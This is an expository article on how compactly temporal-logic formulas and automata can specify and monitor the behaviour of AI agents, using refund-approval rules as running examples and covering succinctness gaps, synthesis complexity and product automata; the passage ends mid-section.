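# How compactly formal specifications can constrain AI behaviour, and what that means for auditing

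## What is a formal specification of behaviour, and what makes one compact?

A formal specification of behaviour is a statement, in a language with exact rules of meaning, of what a system may and may not do over time. Engineers write such statements about circuits, communication protocols and business processes, mostly because a machine can check them. People can disagree over whether a particular log complies with "refunds need approval", but a formula determines the answer for every possible log, including those its writer didn't anticipate.

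The approach also applies to learned controllers, which are systems that choose actions and whose behaviour comes from training, not from written rules. Examples include a neural network that steers an aircraft and an agent built on a large language model that looks up orders and issues refunds by calling software tools. An auditor cannot read what such a system will do from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and therefore needs a separate statement of what it should do, preferably a short one. How short the statement can be depends heavily on the language it is written in, and a short statement is not always easy to read or check.

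### Traces and temporal operators

A trace is the sequence of states or events that one run of a system produces. Reasoning about traces starts with a fixed list of atomic propositions, which are basic yes-or-no statements about a single step, such as "the agent issues a refund". Each step is then described only by the set of propositions that are true at that step. With two propositions, *refund* and *approve*, there are four possible kinds of step.

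The propositions can be quite elaborate tests. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that monitors the tool calls of language-model agents. Its propositions include whether the agent calls a given tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, and whether a refund is at most $42. A proposed refund of $50 makes the last proposition false, and the logical formula that uses it receives only the value "false".

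A specification divides all possible traces into allowed and forbidden ones. Two formulas that allow the same traces are equivalent, even if one is half a line long and the other fills a page.

The most common language for writing such specifications is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It takes propositional logic, with its "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators that refer to later steps of the trace. Each of these added operators has a counterpart that refers to earlier steps.

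| Operator | Name | Reading at the current step |
|---|---|---|
| `X p` | next | there is a next step, and p holds at it |
| `F p` | eventually | p holds now or at some later step |
| `G p` | always | p holds now and at every later step |
| `p U q` | until | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that |
| `Y p` | yesterday | there is a previous step, and p held at it |
| `O p` | once | p holds now or held at some earlier step |
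| `H p` | historically | p holds now and held at every earlier step |
| `p S q` | since | q holds now or held earlier, and p has held at every step after that |

LTL in its original form applies to infinite traces, which suits a server that should never stop. In 2013, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi proposed LTLf for processes that end, such as a customer-service session. LTLf uses the same formulas but interprets them over finite traces, which can change their meaning substantially. For example, `G X true` ("there is always a next step") holds on every infinite trace but on no non-empty finite trace, because the last step has no successor.

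Pure-past LTL keeps only the backward-looking operators. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, evaluate pure-past formulas at the last step of a finite trace, whereas LTLf formulas are evaluated at the first. Operator definitions can also differ slightly. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, define "until" and "since" to skip the current step, so anyone who copies a formula from one tool to another has to check whether both tools do the same.

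### No refund before approval

Consider an agent that handles refunds under the rule "no refund before approval". In LTLf:

`(¬refund U approve) ∨ G ¬refund`

The left half covers traces in which an approval occurs with no refund before it, and the right half covers traces without any refund. Xiao and colleagues use a formula of the same form for "refund only after a policy check". In pure-past LTL the rule becomes `H (refund → O approve)`, which means that at every step so far, a refund implies an approval at that step or earlier. The two formulas allow the same traces.

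The right half of the formula matters because "until" requires its second part to happen. Under `¬refund U approve` alone, a session in which the customer asks about opening hours and leaves is a violation, because nobody approved anything. Sometimes this stricter form is intended. In one worked example, Xiao and colleagues deliberately require that an approval occur, and *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (2025) uses the same form for a process rule that allows no manual check until an automatic check has occurred.

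The refund rule can also be written as a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) with three states. A DFA consists of an alphabet of possible steps, a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each combination of state and step. It accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state when the trace ends.

| State | Step with neither event | Step with an approval | Step with a refund only |
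|---|---|---|---|
| waiting (start, accepting) | waiting | cleared | breach |
| cleared (accepting) | cleared | cleared | cleared |
| breach (not accepting) | breach | breach | breach |

If the agent looks up an order, obtains approval and then issues the refund, the automaton stays in *waiting*, moves to *cleared* and remains there, so it accepts. If the agent looks up the order and issues the refund before obtaining approval, the automaton moves from *waiting* to *breach* on the second step and stays there despite the later approval. The stricter version of the rule uses the same table, except that *waiting* no longer accepts.

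The table also shows that once the automaton reaches *cleared*, every later refund passes, for any customer and any number of times. The English sentence leaves this vague. If the company wants one approval per refund, this is the wrong specification, and the automaton would need an arrow from *cleared* back to *waiting*.

A nondeterministic finite automaton, or NFA, may have several possible next states for the same step, or none. It accepts a trace if at least one of its possible runs ends in an accepting state. For example, an NFA can check the property "the third step from the end was a refund" by staying in its start state throughout and also branching off at each refund into a chain that accepts exactly two steps later. A DFA has only one run on each trace, and the number of remaining steps isn't known when a refund arrives, so its states have to record the last three steps.

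On finite traces, nondeterminism affects only the size of the automaton. Alpern and Schneider (1986) recall in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* that some DFA also recognises any set of finite sequences that an NFA recognises. They add that this equivalence fails for Büchi automata, the standard machines for infinite traces, which accept when a run visits an accepting state infinitely often. Aminof and colleagues argue that the difficulty of making Büchi automata deterministic has held back the automatic construction of programs from LTL specifications, and this is one of their main reasons for building on finite-trace logics.

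### Safety and liveness

Specifications also differ in when a violation can come to light. A safety property rules out some bad event, and any trace that violates it does so within a finite prefix that no continuation can repair. A liveness property requires that something good happen eventually, and no finite prefix can rule that out. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made both ideas exact. Write P for a set of infinite traces:

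- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite prefix α such that αβ lies outside P for every continuation β.
- P is a liveness property if every finite prefix α has some continuation β such that αβ lies in P.

"No refund before approval" is a safety property because the bad event, a premature refund, happens at an identifiable step. "Every refund eventually leads to a confirmation message", or `G (refund → F confirm)`, is a liveness property because the message may still come, however long the customer has waited. Adding a deadline of, say, three steps turns it into a safety property, because missing the deadline is a bad event.

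Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider give "until" as an example. The strict refund rule has this form, since it forbids refunds before approval, which is a safety property, and requires an approval at some point, which is a liveness property. They prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

The contrast is somewhat weaker for finite traces, because any requirement still undecided is settled when the session ends. ContrAgent treats the missing confirmation as pending while the session runs and as a failure if the session ends without it. A monitor (a program that checks a trace against a specification, live or afterwards) can stop a premature refund before it goes out, but it can't report a missing confirmation until the session ends.

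### Expressiveness and succinctness

Expressiveness concerns which sets of traces a language can define at all. A two-state automaton can accept exactly the traces with an even number of refunds by switching state at each refund, but no LTLf formula can define that set. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) states that LTLf has the same power as first-order logic over finite traces, which is strictly less than that of regular expressions. The paper uses an extension, LDLf, which adds regular expressions to the logic and can define every set of traces that a finite automaton can recognise.

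Succinctness concerns how many symbols a definition takes. LTLf and pure-past LTL are equally expressive, since they define exactly the same sets of traces. But Aminof and colleagues note that translating a formula from either one to the other can make it exponentially longer in the worst case.

The literature measures the size of a specification in more than one way. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) defines the length of a formula as the number of temporal operators and connectives in it. The refund rule then has length five in LTLf and three in pure-past LTL, if the arrow counts as one connective. For automata, Aminof and colleagues count states and hold the list of propositions fixed. Bergsträßer and colleagues use the length of the shortest binary encoding, which applies to formulas, automata and neural networks.

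All of these measures take the vocabulary as given, and vocabulary can hide a good deal. ContrAgent's rule for "at most two transfers" is `G (Cnt(t) ≤ 2)`, with a counter that the software keeps outside the formula. Without the counter, a direct LTLf version is

`¬F (t ∧ X F (t ∧ X F t))`

and it gains another layer each time the limit goes up by one. The first formula is shorter partly because its proposition already does the counting.

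With a measure fixed, Bergsträßer and colleagues define succinctness as follows. Let C₁ and C₂ be two description languages and f a function from numbers to numbers. C₁ is *f-more succinct* than C₂ if there is a family of trace sets L₁, L₂, L₃, …, with a description Rₙ of each Lₙ in C₁, such that every description R′ₙ of Lₙ in C₂ satisfies

`|R′ₙ| > f(|Rₙ|)`

where the bars stand for size. In words: for some family of trace sets, even the shortest description in C₂ is longer than f of the size of the description in C₁. The gap is exponential if f grows at least as fast as 2 to the power c·nᵈ for some positive constants c and d, and doubly exponential if that whole expression is itself the exponent of a further 2.

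A stricter refund policy, which requires n separate approvals in any order, gives a family of this kind. The formula is n copies of the original rule joined by "and", so its length grows roughly in proportion to n. A DFA needs one state for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of approvals that may have arrived so far, plus one for a breach. That makes three states for one approval, as in the table above, 1,025 for ten, and 1,048,577 for twenty.

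The definition requires only one such family. A single trace set can't establish a gap, because the gap concerns how formula size grows. An exponential gap between two languages also implies nothing about the size of the particular formula an auditor is reading. The plain refund rule, for example, is tiny in every form shown here. The relation doesn't rank languages either, since LTLf and pure-past LTL are each exponentially more succinct than the other on different families. A guarantee about every formula requires a different kind of result, a translation that never exceeds a stated size, which Bergsträßer and colleagues define separately as bounded expansion.

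Shorter descriptions usually make for harder questions, since an algorithm has to unfold what the description packs together. To find out whether a DFA accepts any trace at all, a program only has to look for a path from the start state to an accepting one. The same question about a formula, whether any trace satisfies it, goes by the name of satisfiability, and it is harder. Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources they need as the input grows:

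- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input.
- NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers come with evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
- EXPSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with an exponential amount of memory.

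Each class includes the ones before it. Most researchers believe that P and PSPACE differ, but nobody has proved it; EXPSPACE is provably larger than PSPACE. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Satisfiability for LTLf is PSPACE-complete. These results again describe the worst case, and a computer can easily handle a formula with five operators.

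### The four tasks of an audit

An audit checks whether a system meets its specification and whether the specification captures what its writers meant. This involves four tasks, which take very different amounts of effort.

Someone has to read the specification and compare it with the policy, which exists only in ordinary language, so no algorithm can certify that the two match. When ContrAgent's language model drafts a formula from a policy document, the system translates the formula back into English for a human reviewer. Xiao and colleagues tested their method only with rule sets that people had inspected, and they leave the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work. The reviewer of the refund rule would have to notice whether `∨ G ¬refund` is present and know what its absence means.

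The rules in a specification must also be consistent with one another. Xiao and colleagues test whether any trace satisfies all the rules in a library together and, if none does, search for the smallest sets of rules that conflict. This test misses conflicts that arise only after certain events. De Giacomo and colleagues describe a ticket-booking process in which payment must eventually lead to a ticket, while a ticket and a cancellation exclude each other. Both rules hold if the customer never pays, so they are jointly satisfiable. But if a customer pays and then cancels, the first rule requires a ticket and the second forbids one. Each rule could still be satisfied on its own at that point, so only a monitor that checks them together reports the violation immediately.

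A monitor can also check the traces themselves, live or recorded. The monitors of De Giacomo and colleagues return one of four verdicts at each step: satisfied for now, satisfied for good, violated for now or violated for good. In the refund rule's automaton, *waiting* means satisfied for now, *cleared* means satisfied for good and *breach* means violated for good. In the strict version, *waiting* means violated for now. ContrAgent uses the same checker to block a call before the tool executes and to score old logs. The computation needed for scoring grows only linearly with the number of events, but the checker covers only the traces that the monitor receives.

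The remaining task is to prove that the controller itself satisfies the property. Alpern and Schneider define a property as holding for a program if every sequence the program can produce lies within the property. Logs without violations cannot prove this, however many there are. Engineers usually prove a safety property by finding a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For a liveness property, they find a quantity that decreases with each step towards the goal and cannot decrease forever. They can work through such a proof line by line in the code of an ordinary program, but for a learned controller they have to reason about the arithmetic of its weights.

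## How much shorter is one formal language than another?

The refund policy with n separate approvals needs a DFA whose size is exponential in n. For some LTLf formulas, even the smallest equivalent DFA is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The standard example is a rule about repeated blocks of bits.

### The approval-code rule

Suppose a supervisor issues any number of n-bit approval codes during a customer-service session. The session ends with a single refund, for which the agent has to give a code. The rule requires that the supervisor issued this code earlier in the session.

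Three propositions describe such a session. *Issue* marks the start of an issued code, *refund* marks the start of the code the agent gives, and *one* is true at each step that carries the bit 1. With three-bit codes, a session could be issue, 1, 0, 1, issue, 0, 0, 1, refund, 1, 0, 1. This session complies because the agent repeats the first code.

Write Xⁱ for i copies of "next", ↔ for "if and only if", and ⋀ᵢ for the conjunction of the cases i = 1 to n. The rule in LTLf is then

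`F (issue ∧ ⋀ᵢ (Xⁱ one ↔ F (refund ∧ Xⁱ one)))`

The formula requires an *issue* step such that, for every position i, the i-th bit after it equals the i-th bit after the refund marker. This works only if there is one refund, so that the inner `F` always leads to the same place. Extra clauses can enforce this format without changing how fast the formula grows. The case for position i contains 2i copies of X and four other operators, which gives n² + 5n + 1 operators in total.

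A DFA reads the session once, from left to right. When the refund marker arrives, any of the 2ⁿ codes may follow, so the DFA's state must already record which codes the supervisor has issued. Suppose two sessions have different sets of issued codes. Some code is in only one of the sets, and if the agent gives that code after the marker, only one session complies. The DFA must therefore be in different states in the two sessions when the marker arrives, so it needs at least one state for each of the 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of codes.

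| Bits per code | Operators in the formula | Possible codes | DFA states, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 15 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 25 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 37 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 51 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |

An NFA avoids most of this by branching at each issued code into a run that stores only that code. It accepts if one of these runs reads its stored code again after the refund marker. This takes 2ⁿ states, up to a small factor. Going from the formula to the NFA therefore adds one exponential, because there are 2ⁿ codes to store. Going from the NFA to a DFA adds the other, because a deterministic machine has to track all the branches together.

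The same two steps convert any LTLf formula into a DFA. The usual construction gives the NFA one state for each set of subformulas that must hold from the current step onwards, so the NFA is at most exponentially larger than the formula. Determinisation then gives the DFA one state for each set of NFA states that some run could have reached, so the DFA is at most doubly exponentially larger than the formula.

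In the earlier example of a refund at the n-th step from the end, an NFA needs n + 1 states and a DFA needs 2ⁿ, a difference due to determinisation alone. *Determinizing Monitors for HML with Recursion* (2016) uses a family of languages with exactly these sizes to show that the notation for the machine also affects its size. Its monitors are terms in a small process language, where separate branches cannot lead into a shared later state as they can in an automaton. For the n-th language in the family, the smallest monitor has size on the order of 2ⁿ, and a deterministic monitor needs size doubly exponential in n.

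A formula of length m ≈ n² shows only that some DFAs need about 2^(2^√m) states, while the general construction allows up to 2^(2^(c·m)) for some constant c. Orna Kupferman and Adin Rosenberg closed this gap in 2010, for LTL over infinite traces, by finding two shorter formulas for the same kind of rule. Both avoid the chains of X that made the earlier formula's length quadratic. One puts a short position number in front of every bit and refers to the number. The other gives each position its own propositions, so that a bit already carries its position, and the formula's length grows only linearly with n. The worst case for translating LTL into deterministic automata is therefore doubly exponential with a linear top exponent, and no translation can improve on it by more than the constant in that exponent.

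Tourneur and Duret-Lutz (2017) had to correct mistakes in these formulas before adding them to Spot, a software library for temporal logic and automata. One mistake made the central condition ineffective. The condition had the form `F (# ∧ (… U #))`, where # is the marker in front of a block. An "until" formula is true whenever its right-hand side is true at the current step. Here # is already true at that step, so the part shown as dots has no effect. The correction doesn't change how the formula grows, so the theorem still holds. But two specialists had published this mistake in the main clause of a specification only a few lines long.

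With the corrected formulas, Spot computed the smallest deterministic automata for three versions of the rule. They had 12 to 19 states for one-bit blocks, 82 to 147 for two-bit blocks, and 2,240 to 6,206 for three-bit blocks. These numbers exceed the minimum in the table because the automaton must also record how much of the current block it has read. The computer ran out of memory for four-bit blocks.

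### Formulas that look back

In pure-past LTL, by contrast, a program can update a formula's truth value at each step. `O approve` holds now if an approval occurs now or if `O approve` held at the previous step. `p S q` holds now if q holds now, or if p holds now and `p S q` held at the previous step. A monitor therefore needs to store only one bit for each temporal operator, plus one for the verdict on the whole formula. With k temporal operators, it has at most 2^(k+1) states, a single exponential.

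For the refund rule, `H (refund → O approve)`, two bits are enough to record whether an approval has occurred and whether the rule has held so far. Two bits have four combinations, but the automaton needs only three states because approvals no longer matter after a breach. A list of such bits and their update rules describes the automaton without writing out its table of states. Aminof and colleagues call this list a symbolic DFA and point out that it takes only linear time to produce from the formula.

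With a future operator, as in `F confirm`, whether the formula holds now depends on steps that have not happened yet, so an automaton has to keep track of unmet obligations. If a formula leaves several ways of meeting them, a DFA has to track all of these ways at once.

The approval-code rule also gives a lower bound for pure-past LTL. If a pure-past formula with k temporal operators defines the rule, then some DFA for the rule has at most 2^(k+1) states. Every DFA for the rule has at least 2^(2ⁿ) states, so k must be at least 2ⁿ − 1. For ten-bit codes, a pure-past formula therefore needs at least 1,023 temporal operators, compared with 151 operators in LTLf. For twenty-bit codes, it needs at least 1,048,575, compared with 501. For codes of six bits or fewer, the lower bound is less than the length of the LTLf formula, so it doesn't show that LTLf is more compact.

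In LTLf, the outer `F` moves forward to an *issue* marker, and the inner `F` can then reach the refund code, which is still ahead. A pure-past formula starts at the end of the session, where the refund code is available. Once `O` moves back to an issued code, the refund is in the future, and no past operator can reach it. The formula therefore has to list the possible codes one by one.

Reversing the traces makes the pure-past formula the shorter one. Replacing every future operator in an LTLf formula with its past counterpart, such as X with Y and U with S, gives a pure-past formula of the same length that holds on exactly the reversed traces. For the approval-code rule, this gives a short pure-past formula for sessions in which the refund code comes first and the issued codes follow. No short LTLf formula can define those sessions, because reversing it would give a short pure-past formula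 for the original rule, and none exists. Each language can therefore be exponentially shorter than the other.

Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2023), in *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL*, proved both directions, starting from a property that pure-past LTL expresses briefly: some later step agrees with the first step on all of the propositions p₀, …, pₙ. In pure-past LTL this is

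`O (Y true ∧ ⋀ᵢ (pᵢ ↔ O (¬Y true ∧ pᵢ)))`

where i runs from 0 to n and `¬Y true` ("there is no previous step") identifies the first step. The printed version lacks a condition such as the first `Y true`, and so it also accepts every trace whose first step makes all the propositions false.

For the lower bound, suppose an LTLf formula defines the same property. Prefixing it with `F` gives "some two steps agree", and negating that gives "no two steps agree". An NFA for this negated property must record which combinations of propositions have already occurred, since otherwise it would accept a trace that repeats one. That takes doubly exponentially many states. Translating LTLf into an NFA increases the size by at most one exponential, so the formula must itself be exponentially long.

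The 2023 proof instead places the doubly exponential bound on "some two steps agree", which can't be right because an NFA with 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 2 states can branch at any step, store that step's combination and wait for it to recur. The theorem still holds, since the bound applies to the negation, "no two steps agree", and negating the formula adds only one symbol.

It is still unsettled how much longer a specification can become, at worst, when translated between the two languages. *Succinctness issues for LTLf and safety and cosafety fragments of LTL* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best known upper bound is triply exponential, while the lower bound is singly exponential.

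Artale and colleagues' results for safety properties matter more directly to monitoring. Edward Chang, Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli showed that every safety property that LTL can define has the form `G α`, where α is a pure-past formula, as in `G (refund → O approve)`. Artale and colleagues prove that this form can be exponentially shorter than the usual safety formulas, which use only future operators. It was still an open question in 2025 whether the future-only formulas can ever be exponentially shorter than the `G α` form, but they can be in a smaller fragment without "until" and its relatives.

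Many rules are also easier to write as statements about the past. *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* gives the example of a robot that has finished its task and has stayed in clean areas since its decontamination, which can be written with little more than one "since" operator. Permissions are often about the past too, because whether an action is allowed now usually depends on what happened before.

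### What determinism costs in synthesis

The difference between one exponential and two matters most in synthesis, the automatic construction of a program that meets a specification whatever its environment does. The usual method treats synthesis as a game in which the program and its environment take turns choosing the propositions they control. An automaton for the specification tracks the play, and an algorithm searches for states from which the program can force a win. The automaton normally has to be deterministic because the program must act before it knows the environment's later moves, and the right branch in an NFA may depend on those moves.

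The size of the deterministic automaton therefore largely determines how much computation synthesis takes. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in time 2^(p(m)), where m is the input length and p is some polynomial, and 2EXPTIME allows time 2^(2^(p(m))). Synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL and LTLf, but EXPTIME-complete for pure-past LTL. The two classes are proven to differ, so synthesis for pure-past LTL is easier in the worst case.

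Aminof and colleagues carry the saving over to infinite traces with PPLTL+. A formula of PPLTL+ combines statements about the finite prefixes of a trace, and each statement consists of a pure-past formula α and one of four quantifiers:

- `∀α`: every prefix satisfies α.
- `∃α`: some prefix satisfies α.
- `∀∃α`: infinitely many prefixes satisfy α.
- `∃∀α`: all but finitely many prefixes satisfy α.

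The refund rule becomes `∀(refund → O approve)`. The liveness rule "every refund eventually leads to a confirmation" becomes

`∀∃ ¬(¬confirm S (refund ∧ ¬confirm))`

which means that at infinitely many steps no refund is waiting for its confirmation. If one refund waits forever, the condition in brackets stays true from that refund onwards, and the formula fails.

PPLTL+ can define every property that LTL can, but synthesis for it is EXPTIME-complete. Synthesis for the related language LTLf+, which uses LTLf formulas instead of pure-past ones, remains in 2EXPTIME, as for LTL. Both synthesis methods build one DFA for each finite-trace formula and combine the DFAs into a single game, without having to determinise a Büchi automaton.

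But the exponential time bound depends on the length of the specification in pure-past form. For the approval-code rule, that form has at least 2ⁿ − 1 temporal operators, so an algorithm that takes exponential time in this length takes doubly exponential time in n. PPLTL+ therefore helps with rules that have short pure-past formulations.

Automata also don't always need to be fully deterministic. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* considers Markov decision processes, in which an agent chooses actions and the results follow known probabilities. The environment doesn't work against the agent in this setting, and certain automata with limited nondeterminism are enough to compute the best strategy. These automata can be smaller than deterministic ones.

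### Gaps between other languages

An LTL formula is evaluated at a current step and can refer only to that step and later ones. Most languages that define the same properties in less space do so by adding a way to refer to several things at once.

Past operators are the mildest addition. In LTL with past and future operators, a formula can refer to a later step and then back to the first one. An exercise in MPRI's university course *Introduction to Verification* (2012) uses this to require that every later step that agrees with the first on n propositions also agrees with it on one more. The length of the formula with past operators is proportional to n, while the obvious future-only version has separate clauses for each of the 2ⁿ possible first steps. Markey's *Temporal Logic with Past is Exponentially More Succinct* (2003) proved that exponential growth is unavoidable in general.

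First-order logic goes further by using variables to name steps. "For every step x with a refund there is a step y, no later than x, with an approval" uses two variables, and a formula may use any number. According to Grohe and Schweikardt, in *The succinctness of first-order logic on linear orders*, formulas with four variables can be exponentially shorter than formulas with three, while three variables save at most a polynomial factor over two. The gap between first-order logic and LTL is far larger. Wilke (1999), in *CTL+ Is Exponentially More Succinct Than CTL*, notes that Larry Stockmeyer's work implies this gap is non-elementary, which means that no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds it.

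Wilke's own result concerns branching-time logics, which describe the tree of everything a system could do instead of a single trace. CTL requires a quantifier over runs ("in some run" or "in every run") directly in front of each temporal operator. CTL+ allows several temporal operators under one quantifier, so "some run contains all n approvals" is `E (F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ)`. The natural CTL version goes through the possible orders of the approvals, of which there are 3,628,800 for n = 10. Shorter CTL formulas might exist, but Wilke proved that their length is at least the number of ways to choose half of the n approvals. That is only 252 for n = 10, but it grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ.

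Interval logics describe stretches of time instead of single steps. *Interval vs. Point Temporal Logic Model Checking* (Bozzelli, Molinari and colleagues, 2017) studies HS, an interval logic with an operator for each possible relation between two intervals, such as "meets", "overlaps" and "contains". Over linear traces, HS has the same expressive power as LTL and is at least exponentially more succinct.

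*On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert, 2022) gave the first elementary bound for the opposite direction, from automata to formulas, for deterministic automata over infinite traces. The translation applies to counter-free automata, which cannot count modulo a number and are therefore the only ones with an equivalent in LTL. It breaks the automaton into a cascade of simple machines and builds the formula one level at a time. The formula's length is at most triply exponential in the size of the automaton, but much shorter formulas may always exist.

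Exact results exist for traces with only one kind of step, where a property is just a set of permitted lengths. An LTL formula with temporal operators nested n deep has the same truth value on all lengths above n. An NFA can be much more compact. For example, an NFA that accepts the lengths that are sums of 4s and 5s needs little more than two loops, one of length 4 and one of length 5. The largest length that is not such a sum is 11, so an LTL formula for the same set needs at least 11 levels of nesting to distinguish 11 from 12. For sums of 100s and 101s, the largest missing length is 9,899, so the formula needs at least 9,899 levels, while the NFA still needs little more than two loops, of lengths 100 and 101.

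The difference in length is clearest when a specification contains a number. In a language that can write numbers in binary, the 1,000 in "Every refund leads to a confirmation within 1,000 steps" takes ten digits. Plain LTL must count the steps with nested operators, and it needs at least 999 levels of nesting. This follows from a more general form of the nesting fact, which also covers repeated stretches inside a longer trace.

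| Shorter language | Compared with | Gap | Witness or basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL with past | future-only LTL | exponential | later steps that match the first on n propositions match it on one more | Markey; witness in MPRI |
| First-order logic | LTL | non-elementary | a family of formulas that follows from Stockmeyer's work | Wilke |
| CTL+ | CTL | exponential | some run contains p₁, …, pₙ in any order | Wilke |
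| Interval logic HS over linear traces | LTL | at least exponential | operators that relate whole stretches of a trace | Bozzelli and colleagues |
| Deterministic counter-free automata | LTL | at most triply exponential | general translation through a cascade | Boker and colleagues |
| NFAs, one kind of step | LTL | quadratic | lengths that are sums of k's and (k + 1)'s | Boker and colleagues |
| Alternating automata (which can require several branches to accept together), one kind of step | LTL | exponential | a single permitted length, fixed by an n-bit counter | Boker and colleagues |
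| LTL with time bounds in binary | LTL | exponential | "within d steps" | nesting depth, from Boker and colleagues |

Languages that save space in this way tend to have harder decision problems. Checking a CTL formula against a finite model takes polynomial time, while the same problem for CTL+ is NP-hard. *Temporal logic with forgettable past* extends LTL with past by letting formulas disregard everything before a chosen step. These formulas can be exponentially shorter than those of LTL with past, but their satisfiability problem is EXPSPACE-complete instead of PSPACE-complete. For first-order logic over traces, both the gap in length and the time needed to decide satisfiability are non-elementary.

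The tendency has exceptions. LTL with past is exponentially more succinct than future-only LTL, but satisfiability remains PSPACE-complete. Neither LTLf nor pure-past LTL is more succinct than the other overall, yet synthesis is exponentially easier for pure-past LTL. Satisfiability is equally hard for both, because a formula has a satisfying trace exactly when the reversed formula has one. Reversal makes a large difference to synthesis, though, because a program has to act forwards in time.

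### How large the automata are in practice

All these gaps concern the worst formulas of a given length. In *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis*, Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2021) tested formulas from existing synthesis benchmarks: 1,000 random conjunctions and three families of two-player games (Nim, games with one counter and games with two). For each formula they computed the smallest DFA and the smallest DFA for the reversed traces, which is the automaton that the corresponding pure-past formula would need. In theory the reversed automaton can be exponentially smaller.

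The reversed DFA was almost never close to exponentially smaller than the ordinary DFA. Among the random formulas, it was somewhat smaller in several cases, and in many others the two had about the same number of states. In the games, the ordinary DFA was smaller except in a few small Nim instances. With n-bit counters, both DFAs grew exponentially with n. The theory predicts this for the reversed DFA but allows double-exponential growth for the ordinary one.

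Zhu and colleagues conclude that doubly exponential cases may be very rare. They cite supporting work from 2012, in which Deian Tabakov, Kristin Rozier and Moshe Vardi found that the smallest DFA for a temporal formula is often orders of magnitude smaller than the corresponding NFA. The NFA in this comparison is the one a standard construction produces, which can contain many redundant states. The smallest possible NFA is never larger than the smallest DFA, since every DFA is also an NFA. Efficient algorithms can reduce any DFA to the unique smallest one that recognises the same set of traces, but nothing comparable exists for NFAs.

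The approval-code rule also suggests why the automata for ordinary formulas stay small. A DFA can merge two histories whenever every continuation gets the same verdict after both, so the blow-up occurs only when hardly any histories can merge. Under the approval-code rule, each of the 2ⁿ codes is a separate fact that may decide the outcome later. Typical rules about order, exclusion or response depend on very few facts. The automaton for "no refund before approval" has three states, no matter how many orders the agent looked up or how long the customer waited.

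This evidence is incomplete for audits because it comes from random conjunctions and counter games, not company policies. Policies often connect identifiers. For example, a refund must cite an existing order number, or a payment must go to an account that somebody verified earlier. Such rules have the same form as the approval-code rule, with n well above five. Specifications usually avoid the blow-up by leaving the comparison to software outside the formula, with a proposition such as "this order number appeared earlier". This keeps the formula short and its automaton small, but an auditor has to check the software that supplies the proposition. The measurements also cover only formulas compiled one at a time, and combining many constraints can multiply the states again.

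A huge number of states doesn't always require much memory either. The DFA for five-bit codes has over four billion states, but a program can record which codes have been issued in 32 bits, one for each possible code. For twenty-bit codes it needs about a million bits, or 128 kilobytes. A live monitor can easily work this way because it visits only one state at a time.

Synthesis has to reason about all the reachable states, and storing them compactly doesn't reliably make that easier. Zhu and colleagues tried a method that builds the reversed DFA first, then represents the final automaton using one bit for each state of the reversed DFA, without listing the final automaton's states. Within 1,000 seconds and 8 gigabytes of memory, it solved only the smaller Nim games and none of the counter games. The ordinary method, which builds the smallest DFA directly, solved many more.

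## What happens when many short constraints are combined?

A policy usually consists of many short rules, and a session complies only if it satisfies all of them. Joining the formulas with "and" adds almost nothing to their total length, but combining their automata multiplies the numbers of states. Ten automata with three states each have 59,049 combinations of states. Only some audit tasks can avoid these combinations.

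### The product construction

Michael Rabin and Dana Scott showed in 1959 how to build one automaton that accepts exactly the traces that several given automata all accept. This automaton, called the product, runs the others side by side on the same trace. Each of its states is a list with one state from each component, and its start state lists the components' start states. At every step, each component moves according to its own transition function. A combined state is accepting if all the states in its list are accepting. To combine rules with "or" instead of "and", we keep the same construction but make a combined state accepting if at least one state in its list is.

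If k automata have n states each, the product has nᵏ states, but many may be unreachable or redundant. For example, the policy that requires ten separate approvals before a refund has a three-state automaton (*waiting*, *cleared*, *breach*) for each approval. A refund sends every automaton that is still waiting into *breach* at the same step, so *waiting* and *breach* never occur together. A session can therefore reach only 2,047 combinations. Of these, 1,023 contain at least one breach and can never accept again, so a minimisation algorithm merges them into one state, which gives the 1,025-state automaton counted earlier.

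The saving is so large here because all ten rules mention the same event, the refund. Some other products don't shrink at all. Chistikov and Rino (2026) recall in *Intersecting Dense Automata* that for some pairs of n-state automata, even the smallest NFA for the combination needs n² states. In one such pair, one automaton checks whether the number of refunds is a multiple of n, and the other does the same for approvals.

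### Separate tasks and ordered tasks

Suppose an agent that closes customer accounts has to complete n tasks, such as exporting the customer's data, cancelling the subscription and returning the deposit. If the order doesn't matter, the policy is

`F p₁ ∧ F p₂ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ`

and, as with the n approvals, an automaton has to distinguish 2ⁿ combinations of completed tasks. If the policy requires the tasks in a fixed order, it becomes

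`F (p₁ ∧ F (p₂ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ))`

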